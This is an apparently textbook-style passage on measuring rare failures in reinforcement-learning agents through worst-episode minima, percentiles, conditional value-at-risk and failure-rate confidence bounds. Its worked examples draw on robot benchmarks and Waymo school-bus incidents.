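Some evaluations report the worst episode of the test instead of a percentile. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), for example, uses the minimum over the tested seeds to estimate the "deployment floor", the worst result to expect in use. This estimate errs on the optimistic side, because the worst episode in a test can't be worse than the worst one possible. Its expected value also falls as the number of episodes N grows, because an additional episode can lower the minimum but can't raise it.

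The table shows the expected worst return for the two policies in the running example.

| Number of test episodes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.9 | 88.7 |
| 100 | 83.2 | 53.6 |
| 1,000 | 50.8 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.0 |

When both policies are tested on the same number of episodes, the old policy has the higher expected minimum. But if the developer tested the old policy on 1,000 episodes and the corrected one on only 100, the old policy would have the lower expected minimum (50.8 against 53.6), although it fails a tenth as often. A percentile doesn't have this problem, because more episodes bring its estimate closer to a fixed value.

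Comparing two policies by their worst episodes is fair if both tests have the same number of episodes. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) takes this approach for language models with worst@k, the lowest score among k answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. The metric's name includes k, as in worst@32. If one test has 1,000 episodes and the other has 100, a tester can split the longer one into ten groups of 100 and compare the average of the ten minima with the minimum of the shorter test.

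### Where percentiles work well

Percentiles miss rare disasters but are stable, both because a single extreme episode shifts the ranks by at most one place. Tanaka and Mahmood recommend measuring the spread between training runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile, since one extreme run can badly distort the full range. They acknowledge that the choice of percentiles determines which outliers are excluded.

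If a developer rescales the returns without changing their order, the same episode also stays at each percentile, and the confidence interval still uses the same ranks. So a heavy failure penalty, which made the mean hard to estimate, doesn't increase the number of episodes needed to estimate a percentile.

Percentiles work best when damage is common but moderate. Suppose a different correction raises ordinary returns from 100 to 101 but takes 15 points off the return in 8% of episodes, perhaps because the agent now takes a detour. Excluding failures, the mean falls from 100 to 99.8, which is too small a change to detect with a few hundred episodes. The 5th percentile falls from 91.8 to about 87.2, and 300 episodes with each policy would usually be enough to detect that drop.

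Akella and colleagues describe a lane-keeping test in which two neural-network controllers steered a simulated car through a left turn 1,000 times each. Each run's score was the car's largest deviation from its path minus the permitted 2.25, so a negative score meant the car had stayed in its lane.

| | Imitation controller | Barrier-function controller |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on the mean score (lower is better) | −0.248 | −0.375 |
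| Upper bound on the 95th percentile of the score | 0.462 | 1.125 |
| Runs that stayed in the lane | 97.5% | 86.3% |

The barrier-function controller kept the car closer to its path on average than the imitation controller did, but it left the lane in about one run in seven. That rate is well above 5%, so the percentile reflected these failures, and the imitation controller ranked first on that metric. The imitation controller's percentile bound is positive even though fewer than 5% of its runs left the lane, because the bounds include a margin for sampling error.

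## Conditional value-at-risk of return

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average return of the episodes below a given percentile. If the 5% CVaR is 81, the worst 5% of episodes return 81 on average. The metric comes from finance, where its other names include expected shortfall, mean excess loss and tail VaR.

### Definition

If returns are continuous, so that ties never occur, CVaR is the mean return of the episodes at or below the percentile $q_\alpha$:

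$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid R \le q_\alpha].$$

This formula can be badly wrong when several episodes have the same return. Tetteh and Fleming's agent, for example, returned −100 in ten of 100 episodes and 0 in the others. Its worst 20% consists of ten episodes at −100 and ten at 0, so the CVaR should be −50. But the 20th percentile is 0, and every episode is at or below 0, so the formula averages all 100 episodes and gives −10. Averaging only the episodes strictly below the percentile gives −100.

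The general definition takes all the episodes below the percentile and just enough of the tied ones to make up a share α:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\mathbf{1}\{R<q_\alpha\}\big] + \big(\alpha - P(R<q_\alpha)\big)\,q_\alpha\Big).$$

In the example, this is (0.1 × (−100) + 0.1 × 0)/0.2 = −50. *Risk management using conditional Value-at-Risk* calls this step splitting the "atom" of probability at the percentile.

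Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999) introduced a formula that handles ties automatically. Written for returns instead of losses, it is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \max_{w}\Big\{\,w - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(w-R)^+\big]\Big\},$$

where $(x)^+$ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If w goes up by a small amount, the first term grows by that amount and the second by P(R ≤ w)/α times as much. The expression therefore rises until a share α of the episodes lies at or below w, and then it falls. Its peak is at the percentile, and its height there is the CVaR. For the agent above, the peak is at w = 0, where the expression equals 0 − 5 × 0.1 × 100 = −50.

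Papers define α differently, so readers have to check each one's convention. Under Santara and colleagues' cost convention, where 0.9 stands for the worst 10%, a CVaR with α = 0.05 would average the worst 95% of episodes, which is almost the mean. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) also measures cost, but its α is the size of the tail. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's original notation, α is the value-at-risk itself, not a probability. *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines both lower-tail and upper-tail CVaR, with a different symbol for each.

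### Coherence

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, proposed four properties that a measure of risk should have, and called a measure with all four *coherent*. For a score computed from returns, they amount to the following:

- If no episode gets worse, the score doesn't get worse.
- Adding 10 to every return adds 10 to the score.
- Doubling every return doubles the score.
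- If an episode consists of two parts, the score of the whole is at least the sum of the scores of the parts.

A percentile has the first three properties but not the fourth. Suppose a robot does two jobs per shift. Each job independently fails 4% of the time, returning −100 if it fails and 0 otherwise. The 5th percentile of each job is 0, because fewer than 5% of its returns are below 0. But at least one job fails in 7.84% of shifts, so the 5th percentile of the whole shift is −100. A tester who checked the 5th percentile of each job separately would see no problem in either. *Value-at-Risk, Expected Shortfall and Marginal Risk Contribution* gives a financial example in which a single loan with a default probability below 1% has a value-at-risk of zero at the 99% level, but a large pool of such loans has a nonzero value-at-risk.

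The 5% CVaR of each job is (0.04 × (−100) + 0.01 × 0)/0.05 = −80, so by the fourth property, the shift's CVaR is at least −160. The actual value is about −103. The bound holds whether or not the jobs are independent, because each job's average return over the worst 5% of shifts can't be lower than its average over its own worst 5%, which is −80.

The handling of ties also affects conditional value-at-risk. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, compared several definitions that agree for continuous losses and found that some lose coherence when the distribution has jumps. The simple tail average can also change sharply with a small change in level. For Tetteh and Fleming's agent, moving the level from 10% to 11% changes the simple average from −100 to −10, but changes the general definition's value only from −100 to about −91. *Conditional value-at-risk for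 general loss distributions* establishes coherence for distributions with jumps, which include the distribution of results from any finite test.

Coherence doesn't guarantee that a metric reveals rare damage. The mean return has all four properties as well.

### An estimate from 20 episodes

To estimate CVaR from a test, sort the N returns from worst to best and average the first αN of them. If αN isn't a whole number, the last episode counts in part. With k equal to αN rounded down,

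$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\Big(R_{(1)}+\dots+R_{(k)} + (\alpha N-k)\,R_{(k+1)}\Big).$$

Suppose 20 test episodes give these returns:

0, 88, 91, 93, 95, 96, 97, 98, 99, 100, 101, 102, 103, 103, 104, 105, 106, 107, 108, 110

The mean is 95.3. For the 10% CVaR, αN is 2, and the two worst returns average (0 + 88)/2 = 44. For the 12% CVaR, αN is 2.4, so the third-worst return gets a weight of 0.4:

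$$\frac{0 + 88 + 0.4\times 91}{2.4} \approx 51.8.$$

Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the same answers. At the 10% level, it peaks at w = 88, where it equals 88 − 88/2 = 44.

The 10th percentile of this test is 88, and it would still be 88 if the failed episode had returned 40 or −10,000. The 10% CVaR would be 64 in the first case and −4,956 in the second. This sensitivity to severity also means that a single episode can change the estimate a lot. If the failed episode had returned a normal 100, the CVaR would have been 89.5 instead of 44.

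At levels below 1/N, where N is the number of test episodes, the estimate is the worst return, because the tail contains less than one full episode. Testers sometimes apply the same formula to the scores of several training runs, but the result then describes the training procedure, not a single policy.

### How much a rare failure moves CVaR

Suppose that a correction introduces a failure with return ℓ in a share p of episodes, and that p is smaller than α. Among N episodes, the worst group has αN members. The pN failures enter this group and push out its best members, which returned about $q_\alpha$. (A few of the failures may replace episodes that were already in the group, which makes a small difference.) The group's total falls by about $pN(q_\alpha-\ell)$, and dividing by αN gives the change in its average:

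$$\Delta\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx -\frac{p}{\alpha}\,(q_\alpha-\ell).$$

Failures that occur with probability p lower the mean return by only about p times the loss. They lower CVaR by roughly 1/α times as much, or 20 times as much at the 5% level. But CVaR still dilutes the loss from any failure rarer than α.

The table gives the exact values for the running example. At a level of 100%, CVaR is the mean return.

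| Tail level α | CVaR before | CVaR after |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.95 | 100.50 |
| 5% | 88.8 | 81.4 |
| 1% | 82.3 | 43.3 |
| 0.5% | 76.8 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 41.1 | 0 |

The 5% CVaR drops by about 7.3 points, although the 5th percentile rises from 91.8 to 92.5. The additional failures, in 0.45% of episodes, lower the CVaR by about 0.0045/0.05 × 92 ≈ 8.3 points, and the gain in ordinary episodes adds back about one point. CVaR also changes gradually with the level, so a tester who picks a somewhat unsuitable level still sees part of the damage, whereas a percentile at that level could miss it entirely.

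A smaller increase in failures could still go unnoticed. If the correction had only doubled the failure rate, from 0.05% to 0.1%, the one-point gain in ordinary episodes would have almost exactly offset the damage, and the 5% CVaR would have stayed at 88.8.

When failures are more common than α, they fill the whole tail, and CVaR stops responding to how often they occur. The corrected policy's 0.5% CVaR is 0, and it would still be 0 if the agent failed twice as often. CVaR at a very low α therefore can't show whether a second correction has made a bad policy fail more often.

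Subtracting CVaR from the mean removes the effect of a general shift in returns. The difference is the CVaR deviation, one of nine measures of spread that Luo and colleagues tried as penalties in training. In the running example, it rises from 11.2 to 19.1, and the one-point gain no longer offsets any of the change. But the deviation also rises when a correction improves ordinary episodes and leaves the worst ones unchanged, so an increase isn't proof of damage.

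Santara and colleagues note that, for a normal distribution, CVaR at a given level is a fixed number of standard deviations from the mean. At the 5% level, that number is about 2.06. The corrected policy's ordinary episodes alone would have a 5% CVaR of 90.7, and failures account for the entire difference between that and the 81.4 for all episodes.

### How many episodes one policy needs

The estimate of CVaR at level α is the average return of the worst αN of N test episodes. The other episodes only determine which ones count as the worst. With 1,000 episodes, the 5% CVaR is the average of 50 returns and the 1% CVaR is the average of 10.

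Each failure among those 50 lowers the estimate by about 1.85 points. With the two to nine failures that are typical of the corrected policy, the estimated 5% CVaR lies between about 87 and 74. For large N, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big[(q_\alpha-R)^+\big]}{N}}.$$

This comes to about 4.1 points for 1,000 episodes, compared with 0.28 for the mean return. To bring it down to one point, the tester needs about 17,000 episodes with the corrected policy but only 1,800 with the old one, which has fewer failures to count. For the corrected policy's 1% CVaR, the figure is nearly 390,000. A tester rarely needs that much precision at the 1% level, because the damage there is 39 points instead of seven. (A comparison of two policies has to allow for the errors in both estimates.)

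The estimate also tends to be too high. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, the tester picks the w that gives the largest value on the test data, so chance variation in the data raises the estimate on average. With 20 episodes, the estimated 5% CVaR of the corrected policy is the worst return. Its average over many such tests is about 83, slightly above the true 81.4. But about nine in ten of those tests contain no failure and give an estimate around 92, while the others give 0.

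Santara and colleagues' small tests have the same weakness. On a task with a two-legged walking robot, the 10th percentile of return was about 5,403 for the expert and 5,314 for a policy trained with a standard method to imitate it. CVaR was about 2,311 for the expert and 3,359 for the imitator, which reverses the ranking. The two metrics can therefore disagree on real data, but each tail held only five episodes, so the results are weak evidence about which policy was safer.

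### Guaranteed bounds

The standard error is only an approximation, and a poor one if the test contains few failures. Concentration bounds hold for every test length. Brown (2007), in *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk*, proved one for returns that have a continuous distribution and a limited range. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CVaR lies below the estimate by no more than

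$$(\text{range of returns})\times\sqrt{\frac{5\ln(3/\delta)}{\alpha N}}.$$

The product αN in the denominator is the number of episodes in the tail.

Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, took another approach that doesn't require continuity. Pariente and Indelman later rewrote their result in a form that is easier to interpret. For returns, it works as follows:

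1. Calculate $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2N)}$. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true share of episodes below any given return exceeds the share in the test by at most ε.
2. Assume the worst, namely that an extra share ε of all episodes has the lowest possible return, $r_{\min}$.
3. Fill the remaining α − ε of the tail with the worst episodes from the test.

The resulting lower bound is

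$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \;\ge\; \Big(1-\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\Big)\,\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{\alpha-\varepsilon} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}\,r_{\min}.$$

If ε is at least α, the imagined episodes fill the tail and the bound is $r_{\min}$. At 95% confidence, a tester needs about 600 episodes to get a bound above $r_{\min}$ for the 5% CVaR, and about 15,000 for the 1% CVaR.

The next table applies both bounds to the corrected policy at 95% confidence. It assumes that returns lie between 0 and 120 and that the test happens to match the true distribution. The distribution isn't continuous because the failures all return exactly 0, but the tester can satisfy Brown's condition by adding a tiny random number to each return.

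| Episodes | 5% CVaR (true value 81.4): Thomas and Learned-Miller | 5% CVaR: Brown | 1% CVaR (true value 43.3): Thomas and Learned-Miller | 1% CVaR: Brown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.9 | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 58.9 | 57.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 74.3 | 73.8 | 9.5 | 26.1 |

A thousand episodes provide almost no guarantee, even at the 5% level. At the 1% level, Brown's bound is better for long tests because its margin grows as 1/√α instead of 1/α as the level α falls. The newer bound's advantage is that it depends on the lowest possible return but not the highest. The original paper named the wrong end of the range, an error Thomas (2020) corrected in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*.

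The newer bound is loose because step 1 has to hold for all returns at once. With 10,000 episodes, ε is about 1.2%. But if a tester defines failure in advance and sees none in 10,000 episodes, the 3/N rule excludes a failure rate above 0.03%.

Later work improves on these bounds in particular cases. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) replaces the range under the square root with the CVaR of the cost, which is much smaller if even the bad episodes are far from the worst possible. The tester doesn't know that CVaR, so the bound can't be computed directly. For returns without a fixed range, *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) derives bounds that rely on assumptions about how quickly extreme values become rare.

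### Extrapolating the tail

Extreme value theory offers a way to estimate the CVaR at levels too low for the available test. According to the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, the far tails of many different distributions have nearly the same shape. If u is a low threshold and Y = u − R is the shortfall of an episode below it, then for a low enough u,

$$P(Y\le y \mid R<u) \approx 1-\Big(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\Big)^{-1/\xi}.$$

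When a return threshold u is low enough, the shortfalls below it usually follow approximately a generalized Pareto distribution. Its scale σ describes how large the shortfalls are, and its shape ξ describes how slowly larger shortfalls become rarer. The tester chooses u, fits σ and ξ to the shortfalls in the test, and uses the fitted distribution to estimate conditional value-at-risk at more extreme levels. If u is too high, the fit includes ordinary episodes, for which this approximation doesn't hold. If u is too low, too few episodes remain for the fit.

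Somayaji NS, Wang and colleagues built this curve into the part of an agent that predicts returns during training (*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning Using Extreme Value Theory*). They report that this reduced the variance of the risk estimates, including CVaR.

The method assumes that the unseen part of the tail continues the part in the data, and this can fail completely after a correction. Suppose a test of 100 episodes with the corrected policy contains no failures, as most such tests do. The threshold is the 5th percentile, about 92.8, and the shortfalls below it average about 2.1 points. In the simplest case, ξ = 0, the fitted curve is an exponential with σ equal to that average, and the extrapolated CVaR is

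$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = u - \sigma\ln\frac{0.05}{\alpha} - \sigma.$$

For α = 0.1%, this extrapolation gives about 82.5, but the true value is 0. The estimate is close to what ordinary episodes alone would give (84.2), but the failures come from a different mechanism, which ordinary episodes contain no information about. Extrapolation is better suited to quantities that worsen gradually, such as a car's smallest distance to other cars, where near misses provide information about collisions.

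### When a catastrophe doesn't lower the return

All of this assumes that catastrophic episodes have low returns. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) point to a common case in which the return has no such low tail. Their training method, also called SHAPO, reacts more strongly to rare unsafe actions. They added it to PPO, a standard training algorithm, and tested it on three simulated robots. Two of them, Ant and Walker2d, can fall over, which ends the episode and stops further reward. The third, HalfCheetah, has no failure that ends the episode, so it keeps collecting reward however it moves.

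SHAPO helped substantially with the first two robots but only a little with HalfCheetah. Mani and colleagues attribute this to HalfCheetah's returns having no meaningful lower tail. Their plots show returns and falls during training, not the tail itself, and the robots differ in other ways. But Santara and colleagues' older measurements, on earlier versions of similar tasks, fit the explanation. For the expert policies, the average return of the worst 10% of episodes was 57% below the 10th percentile for the walking robot, 53% for a humanoid, 29% for a hopping robot and only 2% for HalfCheetah.

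In the HalfCheetah task, Somayaji NS and colleagues treated speeds above 2.5 as unsafe and applied a penalty with 5% probability when the robot exceeded that limit. The task rewards speed, so without the penalty the unsafe episodes would be among those with the highest returns. A correction that made the robot exceed the limit more often would then leave the CVaR unchanged or raise it.

Ending the episode doesn't always lower the return either. The car in the valley gets −1 per step, so if it crashed after 20 steps and the episode ended, its return would be −20, far better than the about −84 of a successful trip. A correction that caused such crashes would improve the mean return, and the crashes would never appear in the low tail.

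The tester can avoid these problems by computing CVaR from a separate safety cost. But if the cost is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the CVaR at the high-cost end is the failure rate divided by α, up to a maximum of 1. Mani and colleagues found a similar ceiling in the percentiles of their safety cost. For Walker2d, the 95th percentile stayed near 1, so they reported the 80th instead.

### A higher CVaR with a new catastrophe

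CVaR can also mislead when catastrophes do have the lowest returns. Suppose an agent normally returns 100 but fails in 4% of episodes, with a return of 20. A correction removes all these failures and introduces a new catastrophe, which returns 0 and occurs in 0.5% of episodes. The 5% CVaR before and after the correction is

$$\frac{0.04\times 20+0.01\times 100}{0.05}=36 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.005\times 0+0.045\times 100}{0.05}=90.$$

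The mean return also rises, from 96.8 to 99.5. The old failures and the new catastrophe all fall within the worst 5% of episodes, so the change in CVaR is exactly the change in the mean divided by 0.05. CVaR at this level magnifies the difference between the policies, but it weights the failures and the catastrophe relative to each other just as the mean does.

Whether that weighing is right depends on what the returns represent. The correction is a clear improvement if a return of 20 means one broken cup and a return of 0 means two. But if a return of 0 means an injured person, the reward function penalizes injury far too little. Neither the mean nor the 5% CVaR would fall unless the catastrophe returned less than −540.

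A lower tail level would also reveal the catastrophe. The 1% CVaR still rises, from 20 to 50, but CVaR falls at every level below 0.625%. At the 0.5% level, for example, it falls from 20 to 0.

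## Failure and catastrophe rates

A failure rate is the share of episodes in which a defined bad event occurs, and a catastrophe rate counts only the most severe events. Neither requires anyone to decide how many points to deduct for an injury. In the last example, the correction cut all bad outcomes from 4% of episodes to 0.5%, but catastrophes rose from zero to 0.5%. A tester who counts catastrophes separately sees that increase regardless of the return the reward function assigns to catastrophes.

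### What counts as a failure

The failure rate is the probability f = P(E) that a failure event E occurs in an episode, estimated as k/N from N episodes with k failures. E is a yes/no check on what happened in the episode, such as whether the robot fell or the car went too fast, regardless of reward. A speeding HalfCheetah therefore counts as a failure even though speeding raises its return.

A failure rate depends on how the tester words the event. In January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi came upon a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. According to the US accident investigator's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (NTSB, 2026), the car stopped and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms without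 hitting anyone. This is a failure if the event is "the car passes a stopped school bus", but not if it is "the car passes one without human advice" or "the car hits someone".

The failure rate also depends on how severe an event must be to count. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, mentions that Google's self-driving cars had 11 crashes in about 1.3 million miles. That is about 846 per 100 million miles, more than four times the 190 crashes that US drivers report over that distance. But seven of the 11 were too minor to require an official report, and the other four amount to 308 per 100 million miles.

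### Per episode, per hour or per visit

A rate also needs a denominator. Suppose episodes in the running example last two minutes and the agent runs in eight-hour shifts of 240 episodes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per episode | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Failures per visit to the rare state | 5% | 50% |
| Failures per hour | 0.015 | 0.15 |
| Shifts with at least one failure | 11% | 70% |

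A failure rate of 0.5% may sound tolerable, but a failure in 70% of shifts probably doesn't.

The conditional failure rate is the failure rate per visit to the rare state. It measures the agent's skill in that state separately from how often the agent gets there, so on its own it can miss damage from the correction. If the correction made the agent visit the rare state ten times as often without changing its skill there, the conditional rate would still be 5%, but the overall failure rate would rise to 0.5%.

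Violations per episode can also mislead when episodes end early. Suppose a walking robot breaks a speed limit in 2% of its steps and always completes its 1,000 steps, for an average of 20 violations per episode. After a correction, it breaks the limit in 10% of its steps but falls over after 100 steps, for an average of 10. Violations per episode have halved, although the robot speeds five times as often per step and now falls every time. The share of episodes with a violation barely changes, because almost every episode contains at least one under both policies. The tester should count falls separately and report violations per step.

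### Average cost is a different quantity

Research on safe reinforcement learning often reports a cumulative cost instead of a failure rate. The agent receives a cost $c_t$ at each step as well as a reward, and training tries to keep the average total below a limit d:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,c_0+c_1+\dots+c_T\,]\le d.$$

If the total cost is 1 in an episode with a failure and 0 in any other, the average total cost per episode is the failure rate. (Many papers also discount later costs.) In general, the average combines how often violations happen, how long they last, and how bad they are. An agent can meet a limit of 25 by incurring a cost of 25 in every episode, or by incurring 2,500 in one episode out of 100 and nothing in the others.

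*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez et al., 2026) uses a task in which a robot arm has to work around a coffee mug. The cost at each of the 500 steps is the mug's tilt in degrees, so a mug on its side adds 90 per step until the episode ends. An arm that knocks the mug over halfway through one episode in ten has an average cost of 0.1 × 250 × 90 = 2,250 per episode. An arm that tilts the mug by 4.5 degrees throughout every episode has the same average cost but never knocks it over.

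### Reward, forgetting and violations can move separately

Coursey and colleagues studied whether agents that adapt to new conditions keep both their old skills and their safety. In two of their three environments, a simulated robot ran under a speed limit while the researchers removed and restored some of its legs over eight phases of a million steps each. The robot met each condition more than once. In the third environment, a robot arm closed a faucet, pushed a button and closed a drawer, then repeated all three tasks. The researchers trained each method with five random seeds.

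Forgetting is the drop in reward between the end of one visit to a task and the start of the next, divided by how much the agent's reward improved through training. The total cost is the sum of the costs recorded during training, divided by the number of visits. The table shows five of the eight methods on the HalfCheetah robot.

| Method | Final reward | Forgetting | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
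| PPO, with no safety measure | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 |
| PPO with a penalty on moving important weights (EWC) | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 |
| CPPO-PID, which limits cost | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 |
| CPO, which limits cost | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 |
| Safe EWC, which adds the cost to the reward as a penalty | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 |

Three of these methods had the same amount of forgetting, but one had nearly 13 times the cost of another. CPO had the most forgetting and the second-lowest cost. On the four-legged Ant robot, a variant of EWC had the highest reward of seven methods and almost no forgetting (0.006). It also had the highest cost, about 11,200 compared with 312 for Safe EWC. A developer who checked only reward and forgetting could easily have picked the least safe method.

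The speed limit explains part of this pattern, because the robot is rewarded for speed and a slow robot rarely breaks the limit. The mug is a better test in that respect. CPO's violations spiked when the arm switched from the faucet to the button, and again when it returned to the button later, although the rule about the mug never changed. Safe EWC had no such spike, but succeeded at only 14% of its tasks, compared with 85% for CPO.

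These costs accumulated during training, so they aren't failure rates of a finished policy. The agents were also adapting to new conditions rather than having a mistake corrected. The averages for the mug are very uncertain. PPO's total cost averaged about 112,000 with a standard deviation of 246,000 across seeds and tasks, which suggests that a few cases account for most of it.

### An exact interval for a failure rate

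If the episodes are independent, the number of failures B in N episodes follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson interval uses this distribution directly. For k observed failures, its lower end $p_L$ and upper end $p_U$ satisfy

$$P(B\ge k\mid f=p_L)=0.025,\qquad P(B\le k\mid f=p_U)=0.025.$$

$p_L$ is the failure rate at which the probability of k or more failures is 2.5%, and $p_U$ is the rate at which the probability of k or fewer is 2.5%. With no failures, $p_L$ is 0. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time for every N and f.

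Five failures in 1,000 episodes, a typical result for the corrected policy, give an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.16% to 1.16% for the failure rate. The common normal approximation gives 0.06% to 0.94%, which is too low at both ends. When there are no failures, the approximation is unusable because its interval has zero width.

For the four more serious Google crashes, the exact confidence interval for the crash rate is about 84 to 788 per 100 million miles. This range includes both the reported human crash rate of 190 and the estimate of 382 that Kalra and Paddock cite, which counts unreported crashes. Four crashes are therefore too few to show whether the cars crashed more often than human drivers.

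### The rule of three

For a test without failures, the useful question is how high the failure rate could still be. The calculation is the same as for the smallest useful test of a percentile, with the failure rate f in place of the tail level. Setting $(1-f)^N$ equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives the 95% upper bound:

$$f = 1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients with no complications. The rule's upper bound of 3/N puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side. The Clopper–Pearson interval allows only 2.5% there, so its upper end is higher, at about 3.7/N.

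In the running example, a test of 1,000 episodes has a 61% chance of containing no failures before the correction and a 0.7% chance after it, so most tests of this size would expose the damage. A test with no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.3%, below the corrected policy's true rate of 0.5%. A thousand episodes would not reliably expose a rarer event. If one failure in ten were a catastrophe, the corrected policy's catastrophe rate would be 0.05%, and 61% of tests would contain no catastrophes.

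The upper bound on a policy's failure rate depends on the number of test episodes as well as how often the policy fails. No failures in 300 episodes give a bound of 1%, while two failures in 3,000 give a bound of 0.21%, but the lower bound doesn't show that the second policy is safer. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons based on the rule of three can be incoherent. Comparing two policies requires a test of the difference between their failure rates.

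### What one in a million costs

To show with 95% confidence that a policy fails at most once in a million episodes, a tester needs three million episodes without a failure. A simulator that runs 100 episodes per second can complete them in a little over eight hours, but a physical robot with two-minute episodes would need more than 11 years of continuous operation.

A single failure ruins this test, and even a good policy may have one. If the policy's true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of passing. To have a 90% chance, it must fail no more than about once in 28 million episodes, so it has to be 28 times as reliable as the test is meant to show. A longer test can allow some failures:

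| Failures allowed | Episodes needed | Failure rate that gives a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 1 in 28 million |
| 1 | 4.7 million | 1 in 8.9 million |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 1 in 2.4 million |

The tester must set the length of the test and the number of allowed failures before testing starts. Importance sampling, which tests more often where failure is likely and reweights the results, can make the test much shorter.

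Kalra and Paddock applied the same calculation to self-driving cars. US drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as an independent trial, they calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles. Driverless Future objects that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people, which raises the 275 million miles to 291 million.

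The numbers are less daunting now than in 2016 because Waymo had data from more than 170 million driverless miles by May 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars after some failed to avoid flooded roads* (2026). But Waymo keeps releasing new software, and miles driven with an old version are only indirect evidence about the current one.

### Evidence from before the correction

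*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much evidence from before a change counts after it. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which finds the lowest confidence consistent with a few stated beliefs. In the paper's example, an assessor is 80% sure that a car fails in at most one in 10,000 traffic scenarios, both before and after a change, and 90% sure that the change makes things no worse. After 200 new scenarios without a failure, the assessor can be 84.4% confident that the car now fails in at most one in 1,000 scenarios. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from before the change raises this to 89.9%, which makes those old scenarios worth about 120 new ones.

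In this example, driving conditions change from winter to summer while the software stays the same. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work, although *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) lists earlier results for evolving vehicles that also assume an improvement. After a policy correction, the tester is trying to check that assumption, so a tester who suspects damage in rare states can't start out 90% sure that there is none.

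### Incident counts without exposure

Incident counts before and after a fix are hard to interpret without the exposure, meaning the number of times an incident could have happened. This is true even for cars in regular service, which should provide excellent evidence because they cover far more miles than any test fleet.

In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, the software then determined that some cars stopped for a school bus were in its way, and they drove on while its lights were still flashing. The feature for getting out of a bus's way already existed, but it caused this behavior only after the prediction method changed. Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions, and it installed a fix on all affected cars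 between 5 and 17 November.

A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents identified in the regulator's filing came after 17 November. This could be true even if the fix had cut weekly incidents by 80%, because the first known incident was only eight weeks before that date and the later period may be as long as 50 weeks. Fleet size and school holidays also affect the counts.

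A useful rate would be violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, before and after the fix. Waymo's chief safety officer said its cars navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" (Education Week, 2026), but that figure is too vague to calculate this rate.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have led to a failure but didn't, such as a car passing a stopped school bus without hitting a child. Near misses and minor accidents are more common than serious failures, so measuring them takes fewer episodes. *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?* (Bishop, 2016) made this argument in reply to the RAND report. Bishop proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, because seat belts and airbags will keep most crashes from being fatal whoever is driving. He estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be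 enough. The formula gives 1.6 million crash-free miles for the reported human crash rate, and 0.8 million for the higher estimate that includes unreported crashes.

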